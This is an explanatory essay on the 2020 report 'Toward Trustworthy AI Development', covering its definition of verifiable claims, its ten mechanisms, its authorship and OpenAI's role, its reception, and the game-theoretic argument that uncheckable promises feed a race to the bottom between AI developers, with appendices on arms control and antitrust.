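# The 2020 report on verifiable claims in AI development: its origin, its authors and its argument about races and trust

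## What is the 2020 report, and what does it call a verifiable claim?

*Toward Trustworthy AI Development*, by Brundage, Avin and colleagues (2020), is a report on how artificial intelligence (AI) developers could back their promises about safety, security, fairness and privacy with evidence that outsiders can check. It appeared in April 2020 with 59 authors, several of them at the AI company OpenAI, and grew out of a workshop held in April 2019. Its subtitle, "Mechanisms for Supporting Verifiable Claims", contains the two main terms of its argument.

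The report says that over 80 AI organisations, including Google, Microsoft and OpenAI, had public principles. Its source for the figure, Mittelstadt's *Principles alone cannot guarantee ethical AI* (2019), counts at least 84 "public-private initiatives", a looser category than organisations that build AI. The principles were not binding, and outsiders had little means of telling whether an organisation's conduct matched them. Mittelstadt added that commitments to make AI "fair" or to respect "human dignity" rest on concepts with several conflicting meanings, so they give developers very little guidance.

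OpenAI announced the report with four examples of people who might want to check an AI developer's claims. A user wants to know how well a translation system will protect the privacy of sensitive documents. A regulator is tracing the steps that led to a self-driving car's accident. An academic wants to study large AI systems but lacks the computing power that companies have. A developer wonders whether its competitors follow best practice or cut corners.

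Brundage and colleagues compared trust in AI developers with trust in aircraft makers. Passengers trust an aircraft maker because of the technologies, norms, laws and institutions behind a flight, rather than the company's publicity about safety. The authors conceded in a footnote that recent crashes had shown even this system to be imperfect. The report's scope is narrower than the comparison suggests, because aviation has regulators who can ground an aircraft, whereas the report deals mainly with evidence. Its authors accepted that evidence alone would not ensure responsible conduct. Governments and standards bodies would still have to align developers' incentives with the public interest.

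The report defines a mechanism as any process, system or approach that provides or generates evidence about behaviour. It recommends ten, grouped into institutions, software and hardware. The institutional mechanisms are third-party auditing, in which an independent outside body checks a developer's claims; red team exercises, in which people play the attacker to find a system's flaws; bounties for people who report biases or safety problems; and sharing information about AI incidents. The software mechanisms are audit trails (logs of the steps in building and running a system), interpretability (research into how a model arrives at its outputs) and privacy-preserving machine learning. The hardware mechanisms are security features for specialised AI chips, high-precision measurement of the computing power a project uses, and public funding of computing power for academics so that they can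 test industry's claims.

### What makes a claim verifiable

Brundage and colleagues define verifiable claims as "falsifiable statements for which evidence and arguments can be brought to bear" on how likely they are to be true. A verifiable claim can therefore be false, and some true claims may be impossible for anyone to check.

To be falsifiable, a claim has to be precise enough that some finding would count against it. The report notes that a specific code of ethics can therefore earn more trust than a general one. But an outsider may be unable to check even a precise claim. A user has no way to test "No employee read your messages last month," for example. The ten mechanisms are meant to produce evidence and get it to somebody who can judge it.

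Some claims can be verified with more certainty than others, and the authors hoped only to show that developers could offer more evidence than was typical in 2020. In *Frontier AI Auditing*, a later group with the same lead author (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) set out a four-level scale for this certainty. An audit at the lowest level typically takes a few weeks and accepts the company's own statements largely at face value. An audit at the highest level would run continuously and aim to catch deliberate deception. The group judged the highest level infeasible for now and placed the best current practice at the lowest.

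The report uses "verifiable" in a looser sense than computer scientists may expect. Formal verification seeks a mathematical proof that a technical claim, such as that a program never divides by zero, is certainly true under certain assumptions. Most of the claims the report deals with can never be certain in this way, and evidence can only make them likely or unlikely. The looser sense was also practical, because formal techniques for machine learning were at an early stage. A proof needs an exact statement of what the system should do, which is hard to write for a trained model, and real models were too large for the tools. The tools worked better on the ordinary code around a model. Researchers who ran one on YOLO, a common open-source vision program, found memory leaks and possible divisions by zero. But a proof about such code can't establish whether the company that runs it keeps its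 word.

How well a promise meets the definition depends a good deal on its wording. In an appendix, Brundage and colleagues give six examples of claims a developer might make. They do not rank them, but the examples range from fairly checkable to nearly uncheckable. A claim that the developer follows a data protocol it has specified itself is among the easier ones to check, because its conduct can be compared with the text and a single logged breach refutes the claim. One successful break-in would refute the claim that its cloud services are secure, but failed attempts do little to support it. A promise to work with "appropriately qualified" third parties to weigh the risks and benefits of publishing a system is partly checkable, since records can show whether the consultation took place, but somebody still has to decide who is qualified.

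The rest are harder to verify. A promise not to create or sell systems "intended to cause harm" depends on intention, and a developer whose product does damage can reply that it meant none. A promise to assess and report any harmful social impact covers even harms that only the developer knows of and harms it never looked for. The last promise is to act, broadly, in a way that aligns with society's interests, but people disagree about what those interests are, and a developer could defend almost any decision as serving them. The authors thought vagueness was perhaps the most critical obstacle to checking claims about AI, ahead of the complexity of the systems, the number of parties involved and the speed of the work.

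### From a vague promise to evidence

Safety engineers had faced the same difficulty with reactors and aircraft. A regulator may withhold a certificate until the operator supplies an assurance case, which is a documented argument, with evidence, for a top-level claim such as the safety of a nuclear power plant. Engineers often build one using the method of claims, arguments and evidence, which inspired Brundage and colleagues. A claim is an assertion about the system or part of it, and it counts as an assumption if nobody justifies it. Evidence is the factual basis, such as test results, records of the design and development, past experience or formal analysis. The argument explains why the evidence supports the claim, and engineers should write it out.

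*Safety Case Templates for Autonomous Systems* (Bloomfield, Fletcher and colleagues, 2021) explains that the top claim, "The system is adequately safe", is too vague for evidence to support or refute directly. (Heidy Khlaaf co-wrote both this paper and the 2020 report.) The engineer therefore develops the claim into subclaims, and those into further subclaims, until each one at the bottom can be tested directly against evidence. Two ways to do this are concretion, which defines part of the claim more precisely, and decomposition, which divides the claim into parts. Each step also needs a side claim, which states why the new claims support the old one.

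As an invented example, suppose a company that runs a chatbot promises, "We respect your privacy." Almost no finding could refute this promise as worded. The company first makes it concrete by stating that it covers the text of users' conversations, and that "respect" means limits on who can read the text, what the company does with it and what can leak out. These three limits follow the 2020 report, which holds that people need evidence about data access, data usage and data protection before they let a system learn from their data. The company then breaks the promise into subclaims, one for each limit.

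| Subclaim | Evidence that would support it | Finding that would count against it |
|---|---|---|
| Only the support team can open stored conversations | Access settings; a log of every opening that staff cannot alter; an auditor's comparison of the log with the staff list | A log entry from an engineer outside the team |
| No conversation enters training if the user has opted out | Records of the data behind each training run; opted-out test accounts whose conversations contain unique made-up phrases | One of the made-up phrases in the training data |
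| Nobody can extract a user's conversation from the trained model | Failed attempts by outside testers; a mathematical limit on how far one user's data can affect the model | A tester who recovers a real user's message |

Each subclaim can now be checked against evidence, though some of that evidence is stronger than the rest. A complete log could come close to settling the subclaim about access, while failed attempts to extract data show only that these testers did not succeed with these methods. The mathematical limit, called differential privacy, is stronger evidence, but Brundage and colleagues warn that non-experts may understand privacy differently. Differential privacy guarantees, to a set degree, that nobody can tell whether a given person's data was in the dataset, but someone could still learn something new about that person.

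*Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases* (2025) sorts objections to such a case by what they target. In a rebutting objection, a critic offers evidence that the claim is false, such as a leaked conversation. In an undermining objection, the critic questions the evidence, for instance by showing that staff could edit the log after all. In an undercutting objection, the critic accepts the evidence but denies that it supports the claim, perhaps because the test accounts covered only one of the company's products. The concretion is probably the weakest step in this example. The company could sell a list of who talked to the chatbot and when, and every subclaim in the table could still be true, but most users would think the company had broken its promise.

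AI also creates problems for the method that reactors and aircraft mostly do not. Lee, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems*, point out that engineers build traditional systems to precise specifications, so the safety argument largely holds until the next design change or certification. Developers of current AI models discover capabilities after training, and a company may change its model without notifying the businesses that build on it. A new version of the chatbot's model would leave the subclaim about extraction unsupported until somebody repeated the tests.

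### Trust in proportion to evidence

In the 2020 report, one party "trusts" another when it gains confidence in the reliability of the other's claims from evidence about the accuracy of those claims or related ones. A developer "earns" trust by providing such evidence, and is "trustworthy" if it routinely provides enough. Brundage and colleagues knew this sense was narrow. They cite a well-known account on which trustworthiness consists of benevolence, integrity and ability, and they grant that a developer's values, its dealings with the communities its systems affect and the recourse it offers them matter too. Their definition keeps the discussion to something outsiders can test, although taken literally it would make a firm trustworthy if it regularly published sound evidence of rather poor practices, which is odd in ordinary English.

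The same usage explains why the report calls for "well-calibrated" trust, meaning confidence in a claim or a developer that is proportional to the available evidence, rather than simply more trust. Where people cannot check what developers tell them, the report predicts that some will trust blindly and others will reject blindly, so society will use AI too much in some places and too little in others. On this view, it would be a success if good evidence about a careless developer lowered the public's trust in it.

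*Toward Trustworthy AI Development* gives three reasons for making developers' claims verifiable. First, the people whom AI systems affect, and the governments and civil society groups that represent them, deserve to be able to examine those claims, so as to reduce the risk of harm or of missing out on a benefit. Second, as claims become checkable, users and policymakers can raise their standards for calling a developer responsible. Third, claims that nobody can check may start or worsen a "race to the bottom", in which developers trade away safety, security, privacy or fairness for a competitive edge.

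### What verifiable claims cannot do

The authors chose "supporting" over "ensuring" for their subtitle, and their conclusion concedes three limits. One is that more general claims are harder to check. An outsider can confirm a system's score on a particular safety test far more easily than its overall safety, which is what people mostly care about. Breaking a broad claim into subclaims eases the problem without removing it, as later work on the most capable models shows. *Safety case template for frontier AI* (Goemans and colleagues, 2024) sets out how a developer could argue that a model lacks dangerous hacking ability, but it leaves out of scope the claim that the model is safe to deploy, all things considered.

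Even when a claim can be checked, consumers, citizens and policymakers may never ask for the evidence. Brundage and colleagues observe that people who say they care about privacy often choose products for convenience or brand loyalty. They add that the burden of demanding evidence should not fall on such people.

Even when someone checks a claim and finds it false, nothing may change. Marginalised communities often suffer the most harm from AI, and often lack the political power to resist a technology they consider harmful. The authors propose regulation, which could require developers to provide evidence for their important claims and restrict AI where the means to ensure responsible development are missing.

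## How did the report come about, and who wrote it?

The 2020 report began as a project on trust in AI development as a whole. Brundage and colleagues explain in an appendix how they came to focus on verifiable claims and whose views they missed.

### From trust in general to verifiable claims

The report began with a white paper that set out several dimensions of trust. The final report includes some of them, such as third-party auditing, privacy-preserving machine learning and secure enclaves (walled-off areas of a chip that protect the data and code inside them). The organisers then invited experts on these dimensions to a workshop in San Francisco in April 2019. The 35 people on the attendance list came from universities, industry labs and civil society. Jingying Yang of the Partnership on AI, a non-profit that brings together companies, academics and campaigners, co-hosted the workshop.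 According to the Partnership on AI's *PAI Researchers Co-author Multistakeholder Report on Improving Verifiability in AI Development*, Yang also helped widen participation in the report.

After the workshop, five lead authors managed the writing, and some of the attendees joined them. Specialists drafted the subsections on the mechanisms they knew, so the report developed in fairly separate pieces. After the first round of writing and editing, the lead authors tried to recruit more authors with expertise the workshop had lacked. The pieces then changed a good deal as co-authors and outside reviewers commented on them. The reviewers read particular portions for clarity and accuracy, but nobody formally peer reviewed the whole report.

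Even with the new recruits, the authors' expertise didn't cover every dimension of trust in AI development, and outside reviewers' comments led them to narrow the report step by step. They wanted to avoid overreach and, as they put it, "stay in our lane". One result was the move from trust in general to verifiable claims. This probably explains the slight mismatch between the report's title, which refers to trustworthy AI development, and its contents, which deal with one part of it. It also helps explain why the authors define trust so narrowly, since they had limited the subject to what they could write about competently.

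Miles Brundage and Shahar Avin, two of the five leads, had produced a report in a similar way before. *The Malicious Use of Artificial Intelligence* (Brundage, Avin et al., 2018) examined how criminals, terrorists and governments might misuse AI. It also came out of a workshop, which they chaired in Oxford in February 2017. On the second day, a smaller group voted on which countermeasures seemed useful and tractable, to focus the writing. Brundage, Avin and others then wrote a draft and sent it to all the attendees and other experts. The main difference is that in 2020 the specialists wrote their own parts. Ten of the 26 authors in 2018 were authors again in 2020, and ten of the 35 people at the San Francisco workshop had been at the Oxford one.

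Some of the ideas also came from the 2018 report. It listed open questions about red teaming, bounties for flaws specific to AI, and secure hardware, all of which became mechanisms in the 2020 report. It also mentioned a "race to the bottom" on AI safety between competing groups, but left such threats out of its scope, though it called them real and urgent.

Askell, Brundage and Hadfield (2019) took up that omitted subject in *The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development*, arguing that competition could lead AI companies to invest too little in safety. The 2020 report relies on this paper for its argument about races, but the paper appeared on 10 July 2019, about three months after the workshop. The three had probably begun drafting it before the workshop, since they cite a web page they consulted on 12 March. All of them worked at OpenAI and attended the workshop. They thanked six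 people for comments who later co-wrote the 2020 report, including Jasmine Wang, another of its leads. The two projects therefore seem to have developed at the same time, within the same circle of people.

### Who the authors were

The first version of the 2020 report appeared on 15 April 2020, and a second followed on 20 April. The second version names 59 authors, but OpenAI announced a report by 58 co-authors at 30 organisations. The Centre for the Study of Existential Risk's *Leading researchers co-author unique report proposing ten mechanisms for more AI developers* also refers to "58 experts", above a list of 59 names. Neither announcement explains the difference. The figure of 30 organisations matches the numbered affiliations on the title page, but it slightly overstates the total because some related bodies are numbered separately, such as Google Brain and Google Research, or Oxford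 University and its Future of Humanity Institute.

The five lead authors, who contributed equally, are Brundage and Gretchen Krueger of OpenAI, Avin and Haydn Belfield of Cambridge, and Wang of McGill University and Mila, an AI research institute in Montreal. The other 54 authors are listed roughly in order of contribution. Seven groups of affiliations account for 44 of the 59 authors.

| Affiliation | Authors | Leads among them |
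|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 10 | Brundage, Gretchen Krueger |
| Oxford University, including the Future of Humanity Institute (five authors) | 10 | None |
| Cambridge University, including the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk and the Leverhulme Centre for the Future of Intelligence (the same three authors list both centres) | 6 | Avin, Belfield |
| Mila | 6 | Wang |
| Google (Brain and Research) | 5 | None |
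| Center for Security and Emerging Technology, a think tank in the United States | 4 | None |
| Partnership on AI | 4 | None |

Brian Tse belongs to two of these groups, Oxford and the Partnership on AI. The other 15 authors include people from Intel, the RAND Corporation, Stanford and several European universities. No author listed Microsoft, Amazon, Facebook or DeepMind as an affiliation, so the authors who worked at large AI developers of the time were mostly from OpenAI and Google.

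Only 14 of the report's 59 authors are on the workshop's list of 35 attendees, and Brundage and Avin are the only lead authors among them. Another six attendees commented on drafts, including the interpretability researcher Chris Olah and the AI safety researcher Paul Christiano.

Brundage and colleagues explain in a note on the title page that they listed as an author anyone who contributed substantive ideas or work, which could mean writing, research or review for a single section. Apart from the five lead authors, the people listed don't necessarily endorse everything in the report. The appendix adds that, with so many people and such a wide range of subjects, it was difficult to make sure that all of them fully supported all of the content. Readers therefore can't assume that all 59 authors endorsed all ten recommendations. For example, Yoshua Bengio, the most famous scientist on the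 list, contributed something to the report but may not have agreed with the section on auditing.

The authors acknowledged that the workshop had lacked diversity. Fewer than a third of the participants were women, and none belonged to trans or non-binary communities. There were too few people of colour, especially women of colour, although many women of colour had relevant expertise on trust in AI. They also wanted more people with disabilities, more representation of low-income communities, and more geographic, political, philosophical and religious variety.

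These gaps matter because the report is about who gets to check whom. People from the marginalised communities that AI often harms most might have chosen different claims to verify. Recruiting more authors would not necessarily have closed the gaps, because the leads describe looking for complementary expertise, which is different from experience of being harmed by AI. Every university on the title page is in Europe or North America. Elsewhere in the report, the authors warn that many AI ethics principles may not represent humanity's values as a whole because they come from Western academics and technology company employees, and much the same could be said of the report's own author list.

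### OpenAI's part in the report

OpenAI, which builds AI, helped to write the terms on which outsiders would judge AI companies. Only ten authors, about a sixth of the total, were from OpenAI, but two of the five lead authors worked there, and a third, Wang, did part of the work while at OpenAI, according to a note on the title page. The leads' ties to the company matter more than its share of the full list because only the leads had to endorse the whole text.

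Even in good faith, people who work for a developer know which kinds of scrutiny it could accept, and may find those the most reasonable to recommend. The ten recommendations do require rather little of developers. A coalition should create a task force to research options for auditing. Developers should "pilot" bounties, share more about incidents and run red team exercises, and one or more labs should measure the computing power behind a single project. None of the ten is a proposal for legislation that would bind developers. The Centre for the Study of Existential Risk itself described the mechanisms as "concrete, voluntary".

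A more innocent explanation for this mildness is that several of the mechanisms barely existed in 2020. Brundage and colleagues noted that nobody had yet established techniques or best practices for auditing AI systems, so it would have been hard to demand audits. The text around the recommendations treats private audits as a complement to government regulation rather than a substitute for it, and says that large parts of the public do not trust the dominant developers to regulate themselves. That text, like the report's closing call for regulation, does not read like a defence of self-regulation.

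Other organisations besides OpenAI also had an interest in the report's recommendations. The report suggests that governments could pay for audits through a "regulatory market", in which a government sets the outcomes it wants and private bodies compete to provide the detailed oversight. Gillian Hadfield and Jack Clark, both authors at OpenAI, had discussed that idea in 2019. A footnote's example of such a private body is the safety consultancy Adelard, where another author, Heidy Khlaaf, worked. The Partnership on AI, which had four authors on the report, was building the database of AI incidents that the report cites as a start. The report also recommends that governments buy more computing power for academics, who made up much of the author list. Such overlaps are bound to happen when specialists draft the sections on their own specialities, and they may be worth accepting for the specialists'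 knowledge.

The title page lists each author's employer, and a footnote discloses that one author, JB Rubinovitz, had explored bias bounties before. A careful reader can work out most of the authors' interests from this, but has to connect the details without help. For instance, the footnote on Adelard doesn't mention Khlaaf. The acknowledgements thank about 40 people for comments and name no funders.

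The range of contributors and their printed affiliations make it hard to see the report as a company document, though a group without developers might have asked for more. The better test is whether OpenAI let outsiders hold it to the report, and its announcement was a weak start. OpenAI wrote that it "will be looking to adopt several of these mechanisms in the future", but it didn't say which ones or when, so by the report's own standard the promise is almost impossible to verify.

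### Reception in 2020 and the article in *Science*

The press mostly focused on one of the report's ten mechanisms, paying people who find bias in AI systems. The technology news site VentureBeat opened with this idea when it covered the report in the week of its release, and traced it to a 2018 suggestion by Rubinovitz. Other outlets put it in their headlines, including Silicon Republic's *Experts suggest ‘bias bounties’ could improve AI ethics* (2020) and Global Government Forum's *AI experts call for ‘bias bounties’ to boost ethics scrutiny* (2020). The choice is understandable, since software companies were already paying large sums for security bugs and readers could easily see how the practice might extend to bias. VentureBeat also listed many of the other recommendations, but its story left out competition between developers.

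The *Financial Times* also ran a story, which the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk quotes. Belfield told the paper that, with so many ethics principles around, the group had wanted to know "how to tell if these are really true" and whether developers were following them. This is a fair summary of the finished report, although the project began with a broader question.

On 10 December 2021, the journal *Science* published a shorter and more formal version, *Filling gaps in trustworthy development of AI* (Avin, Belfield and colleagues, 2021). Its twelve authors were all among the original 59 and included all five leads. Two of them, Brundage and Gretchen Krueger, listed OpenAI as their affiliation, and none listed Google. This time two anonymous reviewers had read the text, and the authors disclosed their funding. OpenAI had paid for Brundage's and Krueger's work, and several of the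 others had money from foundations and public research programmes.

Avin and colleagues kept the seven institutional and software mechanisms and dropped the three hardware ones, without giving a reason. They also cited some progress since 2020. In July 2021 Twitter offered bounties to researchers who found biases in its image-cropping algorithm. The Partnership on AI's incident database was running, and the Center for Security and Emerging Technology had sorted the database's reports into three categories, with over 100 incidents in each. The European Commission had proposed an AI regulation that included incident sharing, audit trails and third-party auditors. These are early steps, and Avin and colleagues don't claim that the 2020 report caused any of them.

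The twelve authors were firmer than the 2020 report's 59 authors about what should follow a failed audit. They wrote that auditing can add to trust only if people trust the auditors and failing an audit has meaningful consequences. They remained as cautious as before about trust itself. They distinguished trust in a technology, which rests mainly on competence and reliability, from trust in people and institutions, which also depends on motives and integrity, and they mostly left motives outside their scope.

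The article left out nearly all of the argument about races. It cited the cooperation paper only on the sharing of incidents. A developer that reports its own failures damages its reputation, so it has little reason to report them if it can't trust its competitors to report theirs.

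## Why would promises that nobody can check feed a race?

Brundage and colleagues make this argument in only a few sentences and cite the cooperation paper by Askell and colleagues for the reasoning. That paper is mainly about why companies might all end up careless even if they would all prefer to be careful. Evidence about how competitors behave is one of several things that could prevent this.

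### How one company's cut leads to the next

Askell and colleagues count a system as responsibly developed if most people would tolerate its risks and accept the evidence behind the risk estimates. Reaching that standard takes time and money. A company has to collect better data, test the system, study its likely effects on society and sometimes do new research to make it reliable. It may also have to accept a worse product, such as a self-driving car with a capped speed, or give up a lucrative one, such as a facial recognition system that would undermine civil liberties. Staff and money used for this work aren't available to help the company finish sooner.

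The delay hurts a company most when coming first brings large advantages. The first company to market may patent its methods or keep them secret, make it hard for customers to switch, and secure scarce researchers, data or hardware before anyone else. Suppose several companies are building similar systems, and each would rather come first than second, and second than third. If one shortens its testing, it becomes more likely to finish first and the others become less likely to. The others then have a reason to shorten their own testing, which cancels the first company's gain and tempts it to cut again. In the end, the companies finish in roughly the same order as they would have anyway, but with riskier systems. The cuts could go so far that winning is barely worth it, even with all the advantages of being first.

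Drug makers also gain from reaching the market early, yet they don't generally race to the bottom on safety. Askell and colleagues think the most plausible explanation is that regulation, liability and market forces make drug makers bear more of the cost of unsafe products. These pressures limit how far competition can lower safety, and they were weaker for AI in 2019. Customers could not judge the safety of a complex model, and often its developers couldn't either. Much of the harm fell on people who had never bought the system, such as defendants misjudged by a biased risk assessment tool. A company can't pay more in damages than it owns, so it has little reason to account for the full harm of the largest disasters. Few rules dealt specifically with AI, and a company could move abroad to escape national ones.

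Checkable claims could help raise this floor, because customers and regulators can only punish carelessness they can see. That effect doesn't depend on what competitors think of each other.

The argument depends on companies benefiting from being first, and Askell and colleagues admit that they may not. A company that enters a market later can copy the leader's research, learn from its mistakes and wait for the regulations to settle, and some economists have argued that these advantages often outweigh those of being first. If they do in AI, speed is worth less and companies have less reason to cut back on safety. The authors therefore describe their paper as an analysis of pessimistic scenarios with at least a moderate first-mover advantage, rather than a prediction. To study something like the worst case, they also mostly treat companies as caring only about profit, though they don't find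 this plausible.

### A game between two companies

Askell and colleagues then reduce the race to a game. Each of two companies either cooperates, by keeping up an acceptable level of investment in responsible development, or defects, by letting that investment fall. Companies that cooperate in this sense still compete on everything else. Four outcomes are possible for a company, and each has an expected payoff:

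- *a* if both companies cooperate
- *b* if it cooperates and the other defects
- *c* if it defects and the other cooperates
- *d* if both defect

Let *p* be the probability that the company assigns to the other one cooperating. This probability is what the cooperation paper means by trust. It is rational for the company to cooperate when

*p·a* + (1 − *p*)·*b* > *p·c* + (1 − *p*)·*d*

The left side is the expected value of cooperating and the right side is the expected value of defecting. Rearranged, the condition is *p*(*a* − *c*) > (1 − *p*)(*d* − *b*). The difference *a* − *c* is what a company gains by being careful when the other is too, and *d* − *b* is what it loses by being the only careful one. The two companies have a collective action problem if both would be better off at *a* than at *d* but neither finds it rational to cooperate.

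The paper names five factors that favour cooperation, each corresponding to one term of the inequality. OpenAI's *Why responsible AI development needs cooperation on safety* (2019), a summary published the same day as the paper, illustrates them mostly with examples from other industries.

| Factor | Change in the game | Example from OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| High trust | *p* rises | Companies disclose what resources they put into safety |
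| Shared upside | *a* rises | Early safety norms prevent failures and misuse, which benefits every company |
| Low exposure | *b* rises | Electronics makers had to stop using lead solder to sell in the European Union, so a company that kept using it did the others little harm |
| Low advantage | *c* falls | A company gains little from making non-standard USB connectors, because they don't fit most devices |
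| Shared downside | *d* falls | After the Three Mile Island nuclear accident, the industry created and funded its own inspection body |

(A footnote in the paper has the directions for *b* and *c* the wrong way round. The inequality shows that cooperation becomes more attractive as *b* rises and *c* falls.)

### When trust is enough, and when it isn't

The paper gives no numbers, but as an illustration, let *a* = 10, *b* = 0, *c* = 8 and *d* = 4. Each company does best if both are careful and worst if it is careful alone. Cooperating is worth 10*p* and defecting is worth 8*p* + 4(1 − *p*), so a company should cooperate if *p* is above 2/3. A company that thinks its competitor is equally likely to cooperate or defect expects 5 from cooperating and 6 from defecting, so it defects. If evidence then raises *p* from 0.5 to 0.8 while the payoffs stay the same, it expects 8 from cooperating and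 7.2 from defecting, so it cooperates.

A bare promise would not have the same effect. A company that plans to defect gets 8 if its competitor cooperates and only 4 if the competitor doesn't, so it also has a reason to promise caution. Careful and careless companies would make the same promise, and a competitor that can't check it would learn almost nothing from it. Each company may then cut corners because it expects the other to, although both would have preferred to be careful. This is probably the best argument for the 2020 report's claim about races. It assumes that the evidence would show a competitor being careful, since proof that the competitor had skipped its tests would lower *p*.

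If *c* is 12 instead, a company does better by exploiting a careful competitor than by matching it. Even when it is sure the other will cooperate, it gets 10 from cooperating and 12 from defecting. No value of *p* is high enough to make cooperating the better choice, so trust alone fails. Game theorists call this case a prisoner's dilemma and the earlier one, with *c* = 8, a stag hunt. Askell and colleagues' definition of a collective action problem covers both. They started from a stricter definition, in which each party does better by defecting whatever the others do, and loosened it to require only that defecting look better given what each party expects of the others. Information alone can solve the problem only in the cases that the looser definition adds. Askell and colleagues expect close competition between the leaders to raise the value of defecting, which makes the prisoner's dilemma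 more likely.

Checking can still help in the harder case if it changes the payoffs. Suppose that an auditor catches a breach in time with probability 0.5, and that the other company then defects as well. A company that defects against a careful competitor now gets 12 half the time and 4 half the time, so *c* falls to 8. The careful company gets 0 if the breach goes undetected and 4 if it is caught, so *b* rises from 0 to 2. Cooperating is now rational if *p* is above 1/2. Checking therefore helps both by raising trust and by changing what each company gains or loses.

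The second effect occurs only if the auditor finds the breach before the careless company has won the market and somebody acts on the finding. Otherwise, *c* stays at 12. Askell and colleagues compare two self-regulation schemes, one in the American chemical industry and one in American nuclear power. Observers generally consider the nuclear scheme more successful, and the authors suggest that this may be because a government regulator can monitor it and impose meaningful sanctions. This comparison is consistent with the arithmetic, but two schemes are weak evidence.

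Brundage and colleagues mention another way to change the payoffs. A company could make a legally binding commitment to donate a large part of any extremely large profits. If many companies did so, each would gain something from the others' success and lose less by coming second.

Companies also compete repeatedly. A company that cuts corners this year can expect its competitors to retaliate next year, which makes defecting less attractive. Askell and colleagues therefore think that treating the race as a one-off game is more likely to overstate the problem's difficulty than to understate it. But they add that if AI progress is very rapid, retaliation may come too late to matter, and the race becomes more like a one-off game.

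In some games, more trust makes things worse. Let *a* = 10, *b* = 5, *c* = 12 and *d* = 0, so that a company does worst when both are careless. Cooperating is worth 5 + 5*p* and defecting is worth 12*p*, so a company should cooperate only if *p* is below 5/7. The more confident it is that its competitor will be careful, the more it gains by cutting corners and relying on the competitor to prevent a disaster. The threat of retaliation is also weak, because a careful company that started cutting corners in response would lower its own payoff from 5 to 0. The cooperation paper mentions these "anti-coordination" games only in footnotes, and the 2020 report's passages on races leave them out. They could arise in AI if one company's caution protected everybody, for example by exposing a flaw shared by all the companies' systems.

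### Opening up step by step

Askell and colleagues propose four strategies for making cooperation more likely. People should correct mistaken beliefs about AI's risks and about how far companies' interests conflict. Companies should do joint research on shared problems, such as safety testing. They should also open more of their development to oversight. Governments, customers and the industry should reward high safety standards and penalise low ones.

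The 2020 report builds most directly on the cooperation paper's strategy of openness, which includes explaining decisions about what to publish, letting outside visitors into the lab and offering bounties for bugs. Askell and colleagues don't recommend full transparency, which could expose private data or release systems that are easy to misuse. They think openness works especially well if companies increase it in stages. For example, two developers might first publish their rules for releasing a model, then their test results, and later let the same auditor inspect both developers. Neither risks much at any one stage if the other doesn't follow, and each completed stage gives them more reason to expect the next. Trust can also break down in stages, so they see some value in forgiveness, which can keep a misunderstanding from leading to a growing loss of trust.

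The game assumes, importantly for this strategy, that each company perfectly understands what the other does and says. Askell and colleagues list this among the game's shortcomings, since in practice it may be unclear whether a company is keeping an agreement, and a company may even underinvest in safety without meaning to. The 2020 report can be read as an attempt to address this problem. Precise claims would help to distinguish cooperation from defection, and the ten mechanisms would supply evidence about which one a competitor has chosen. But the developer in the report's opening example wants to know whether its competitors "will follow best practices", and logs and audits mostly cover what a company has already done, so the developer would still have to judge whether a competitor that was careful last year will be careful when it is about to lose.

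### From companies to states

In an appendix on arms control, Brundage and colleagues extend the argument to states that might limit their military uses of AI. Courts and regulators can punish a company that breaks a rule, but no outside body can force a state to honour a treaty. States mostly rely on reciprocity, so a state that builds a banned weapon can expect others to build it too. This deters cheating only if the others would find out. States that can't check on each other may assume that somebody is cheating in secret and start to cheat as well, so as not to fall behind. A ban could then collapse even though every party wanted it and none had yet broken it.

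Compliance checks are only one of four conditions that the authors think make arms control more likely to succeed. The others are a clear line between banned and permitted weapons, a weapon whose perceived horror outweighs its military value, and a small number of states that have to agree. States have also held back from some weapons without a formal agreement, including neutron bombs and certain kinds of bayonet. Even a well-established ban can fail when states learn of a breach and do little about it, as when Bashar al-Assad used chemical weapons against civilians in Syria and faced minimal consequences.

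AI meets these conditions rather badly. It is widely available and has many civilian uses, and checking military AI is at least as hard as checking commercial AI. States have discussed a ban on lethal autonomous weapons at the United Nations since 2014, and several great powers have replied that if they don't develop such weapons, others will. The authors suggest that hardware may be the easiest part to monitor, because inspectors can count chips and each chip can perform only a known number of operations per second, whereas anyone can easily copy code and models. They stress that the idea is exploratory and would be very difficult to put into practice.

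### The limits that antitrust law sets

Companies face a legal obstacle that states do not. Antitrust law exists to keep competitors from colluding at their customers' expense, and Brundage and colleagues warn in another appendix that even cooperation on verifiable claims could violate it. American courts automatically condemn some agreements between competitors, such as those that fix prices or divide up a market. They judge most others by the "rule of reason", weighing the agreement's effects on competition.

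Safety is a poor defence under that rule. In *National Society of Professional Engineers v. United States* (1978), an association of engineers argued that price competition among its members was unsafe. The Supreme Court called this argument "nothing less than a frontal assault on the basic policy" of the antitrust laws. The cooperation paper makes an uncomfortably similar argument, that competition can make people careless.

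According to the appendix, competitors may still cooperate in ways that benefit customers, for instance by sharing know-how, but they have to weigh the benefits against harms such as higher prices or slower progress. Brundage and colleagues also caution that exchanging confidential research plans could raise antitrust concerns, and they advise companies to set out exactly what they may share. But a competitor's plans may be what a developer most wants to know. An independent auditor might help by reading the confidential material and telling competitors only whether a company had met the standard.

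The law has become less clear since 2020. Both the cooperation paper and the appendix rely on guidelines for collaboration between competitors that the US antitrust agencies issued in 2000. The agencies withdrew them in December 2024, partly because the guidelines did not account for technologies such as AI, according to Bloomberg Government's *FTC, DOJ Withdraw Guidance for Collaboration Among Competitors* (2024).

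In September 2026, the heads of Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google DeepMind publicly backed slower AI development. Huamani (2026), in *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement*, reports that paying subscribers sued the four companies within a week. The plaintiffs accept that each company may slow down on its own, but argue that agreeing to do so together is illegal. In the game, cooperation needs no agreement, because each company can decide to be careful based on what it expects the other to do. Public evidence could therefore support cooperation with less legal risk than a private deal. It might not remove the risk, since the alleged coordination took place largely through an essay by Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, and the other leaders' public replies.

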